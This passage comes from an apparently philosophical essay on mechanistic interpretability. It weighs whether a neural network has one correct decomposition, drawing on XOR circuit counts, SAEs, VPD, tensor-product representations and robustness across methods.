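The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the algorithm-first search. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, but those alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

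These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. If a perfect circuit stays perfect when we add a useless connection, the counts include both versions, though they hardly conflict. The first method also tests each circuit only with everything else deleted, whereas VPD requires the output to stay the same when any of the unimportant parts are put back. That requirement might eliminate many of the circuits. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so it places few constraints on an explanation. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four functions.

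Even so, the counts badly weaken the no-miracles argument for these two methods, because an explanation's success is not surprising when so many others also succeed. If only one of the 45,500 explanations that pass the tests is correct, and the tests favour none of them, each has a 1 in 45,500 chance of being correct.

### One correct division at each level

Pluralists think the search for a single correct decomposition is a mistake. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and that each level has its own mechanisms. One neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as one simple step while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real. The paper concludes that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and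 intervention for a given purpose. On this view, feature splitting need not be a problem, because broad and narrow latents may be useful for different things.

A realist can accept all of this about levels, because there could still be one correct division at each level. The researcher's purpose would then determine only which level to look at. The fact that organs consist of cells, for example, doesn't show that there are two equally correct ways to divide a body into organs.

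This reply works if the competing decompositions belong to different levels, as cells and organs do because every organ is made of cells. Dictionaries of different sizes often don't fit this pattern, because a latent for blue squares overlaps with the latents for "blue" and "square" without being a smaller piece of just one of them. Levels also don't explain the results for XOR, because "this neuron is an OR gate" and "this neuron is an AND gate" are descriptions at the same level. Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the type of explanation the same and still found thousands of competing explanations.

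Pluralists also have to explain why some decompositions are useful for purposes that nobody had in mind when choosing them. A LoRA addition that changes emoticons is probably useful for little else. But if a decomposition found by studying grammar also predicted the side effects of removing the model's knowledge of biology, it would seem to have captured something about the network. Pluralists can accept this as long as they don't treat usefulness as the only standard for judging a decomposition.

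*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends a unique ur-explanation but also accepts Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". These claims are compatible if researchers' explanations are rougher or finer approximations of the ur-explanation. But the paper adds that people also choose how to measure precision. The explanation that best predicts a model's most likely next word may not best predict its rare mistakes, so there may be more than one best approximation even at a similar level of detail.

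### A space of faithful decompositions

Bushnaq and colleagues' method gives results that match only loosely across random seeds. They suggest that a network may have "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all equally faithful to how it computes. They reason that neural networks seem to learn well partly because many different solutions are good, which makes a good one easier to find.

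The fact that many sets of weights can solve a task doesn't quite show that a single network has many correct decompositions, because a decomposition starts from one set of weights that training has already fixed. The loose match across seeds could also mean that training often stops short of the best available decomposition.

Still, a single matrix can have infinitely many equally good decompositions. For any angle $\theta$, let $u = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $v = (-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$. Then

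$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = uu^\top + vv^\top.$$

If the inputs point equally in all directions, removing a piece does the same average damage at every angle, so tests based on ablation, accuracy or the number of pieces cannot distinguish one angle from another.

### What the rivals share

All of these decompositions divide the same plane, so perhaps the plane is the natural unit and the choice of angle is a convention. VPD's grouping step would give a similar result, because it merges pieces that are always important together.

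Some philosophers take this approach to physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention them as a case where rival theories coexist. Structural realists hold that we should believe in the structure that successful rivals share and suspend judgement on the rest.

There are several ways to find what rival decompositions of a neural network have in common. One is to keep the neurons that appear in every perfect circuit, which in the small XOR network include $h_1$ and $h_2$. This method fails when a network has backups, because one perfect circuit may contain A and another may contain its backup, B, instead. The two circuits share the requirement that A or B be present, which suggests treating the pair as one unit. The six neurons that handle the word "an" may be a unit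 in this sense.

What decompositions have in common also depends on which ones we compare. All exact decompositions of a weight matrix share the matrix itself, but this doesn't help us identify its parts. If we also include lookup tables, they may share only the network's outputs. We therefore need a good criterion to exclude bad decompositions before we compare the rest. Even then, the common part can be hard to find. For example, grouping VPD's subcomponents into components raises the similarity between seeds only from 0.28 to 0.32.

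### The choice of format

A further objection to all five criteria is that each one ranks candidates of a form that someone chose beforehand. An SAE describes activations as sums of fixed directions, VPD describes weights as sums of rank-one pieces, and Méloux and colleagues described neurons as logic gates. The best candidate of a given form may still be a poor description if the form doesn't suit the network.

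For example, the neuron $h_1$ has two readings only because a logic gate must be either true or false. If we allow three values, the one obvious reading is that $h_1$ counts how many inputs are 1. So some of the rival explanations of XOR may come from the true-or-false format rather than from the network.

SAEs assume that features are directions and that few are active at once. By discarding weak activations, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs also make the less obvious assumption that a weakly active latent is rarely important. Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD assumes less, because any combination of its components is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. But VPD still starts with rank-one pieces, so it has to split a mechanism that needs a whole plane in two. It then tests the effect of removing each piece separately. This is stricter than removing the whole plane, and the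 researchers don't know whether it causes problems in practice.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a form that none of these methods uses. They begin by noting that if a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. Adding vectors for "subject" and "object" wouldn't help, because the total would still not show which noun was the subject.

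Their proposal is to multiply. Each word is a "filler" with a vector $f_i$, its position is a "role" with a vector $r_i$, and the representation is

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $b$ convert the result to the network's own coordinates. Suppose "cats" is (1,2), "dogs" is (3,1), "subject" is (1,0) and "object" is (0,1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give

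$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

whereas adding the two nouns' vectors gives (4,3) for both.

The researchers fitted this formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for the task input in every layer with the formula's output. With roles designed for each task, accuracy fell by less than 2.4 percentage points on average in every task. They could also edit sentence structure. After they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject, the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time.

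An SAE could imitate this by having a separate latent for every combination, such as "cats as subject". In one experiment with other language models, McCoy and colleagues used lists made from 300 nouns, with 12 possible roles. The SAE would need 3,600 latents for these combinations, compared with 312 vectors for the fillers and roles, plus the shared $W$ and $b$. Both descriptions use one active term per noun, so counting active units can't distinguish them.

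Testing on new combinations can help show whether a network stores each combination separately or builds combinations systematically. The researchers fitted the formula without certain pairings of word and position, then tested it on those pairings. If the network stored each combination separately, the formula could match the held-out words to their positions only by chance, which with three words would be right one time in six. It did much better than chance in every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. This is good evidence that the model builds combinations systematically, and that a list of separate latents would miss part of how it does so.

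However, the researchers supplied the roles, and a detailed set of roles can imitate a simpler one, so a good fit doesn't show that the network uses exactly those roles. Several other schemes for combining fillers and roles are special cases of the same formula, and the experiments can't tell them apart. McCoy and colleagues claim only what these schemes share, which is that the network multiplies fillers by roles and adds up the results.

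### The strong feature hypothesis

Many features seem to be directions in activation space. The strong feature hypothesis is that every variable in a network's computation is a direction, and that each has a meaning people can understand on its own. If so, a long enough list of directions would completely describe the network.

McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that a list of directions, such as the one for "cats as subject", would leave out how the directions are related. The results don't refute the claim about directions, since "cats as subject" still has a fixed direction.

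Some variables may also have no meaning on their own. A program that repeats a step five times keeps a counter, which matters even though it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that produced a certain count might see no pattern, and would have to understand the loop to understand the counter.

A network might also follow a rule without having any variable that represents it. Dennett gives the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thinks it should get its queen out early. This description fits the program's play, but the rule isn't written anywhere in the code, and the behavior results from many other rules working together. If a language model follows a rule of grammar in this way, no dictionary of any size will contain a latent for it. Reconstruction error might not reveal the omission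 either, because the dictionary might capture everything in the activations.

The choice of format is still not arbitrary, because researchers can put two formats to the same test, as McCoy and colleagues did when they asked whether separate combinations could explain their results. But they can compare only formats that someone has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because nobody had yet imagined the one that replaced it.

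### Combining the criteria

If no single criterion is enough to identify the correct decomposition, several together might be, but they can conflict. For example, the sparsest dictionary doesn't always have the shortest description, and the transcoders that agree best across seeds aren't necessarily the most faithful.

To combine criteria into one score, someone has to decide how much each counts. Suppose decomposition A raises a model's loss by 0.02 and uses 300 units per input, while B raises it by 0.05 and uses 200. If the score is the loss increase plus 0.0001 per unit, and lower is better, A wins with 0.05 against 0.07. Raising the penalty to 0.0005 per unit puts B ahead, with 0.15 against 0.17.

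VPD's training objective is a score of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a weight of 0.5 to each of two measures of accuracy, 0.0002 to the penalty on important subcomponents, and 0.0001 to the penalty on frequent use. They chose these values by hand and advise others to adjust the penalties for each new model. Setting the penalty on important subcomponents too high makes the decomposition inaccurate, and setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents active at once. Avoiding both problems still leaves a range of possible values.

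We can avoid weighting the criteria by rejecting only decompositions that do worse than some rival on every criterion. This would eliminate many bad candidates but keep both A and B.

The philosopher William Wimsatt suggested checking whether independent methods detect the same thing, rather than adding up scores on several criteria. He called things that pass this check robust. The physicist Jean Perrin, for example, convinced many sceptics that atoms exist by showing that more than a dozen methods gave roughly the same number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. If three independent tests each have a 20% chance of passing a spurious unit, all three will pass it only 0.8% of the time.

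If the same flaw makes all three tests go wrong, that calculation fails and the chance of error stays at 20%. Few of the tests in interpretability are clearly independent. VPD trains its subcomponents to survive ablation, to be few and to have a short description, so finding all three properties in them is much weaker evidence than finding that units chosen for one property also have the others. The stable SAE latents in GPT-2 are better evidence, because researchers selected them only for recurring across seeds and then found that they also mattered more to the model's predictions. However, both results depend on the same type of SAE.

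The circles in networks that add modulo 59 are among the most robust units found so far. They are visible in how a network represents numbers, isolating one lets researchers predict which sums the network will get wrong, and circles of various frequencies appear in separately trained networks. But this evidence supports only the circles, and researchers who agree about them still disagree about whether the next stage of the computation is one algorithm or two, so a network can have some robust units without a robust decomposition.

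Agreement between tests can also be misleading. Chughtai and colleagues' account of how networks combine permutations passed ablation tests and held up across many networks, but another team explained the same kind of network differently. Chughtai's team had used the matrices in its account to choose what to ablate and to identify the same unit in other networks, so a mistake about the matrices could have affected all of the tests.
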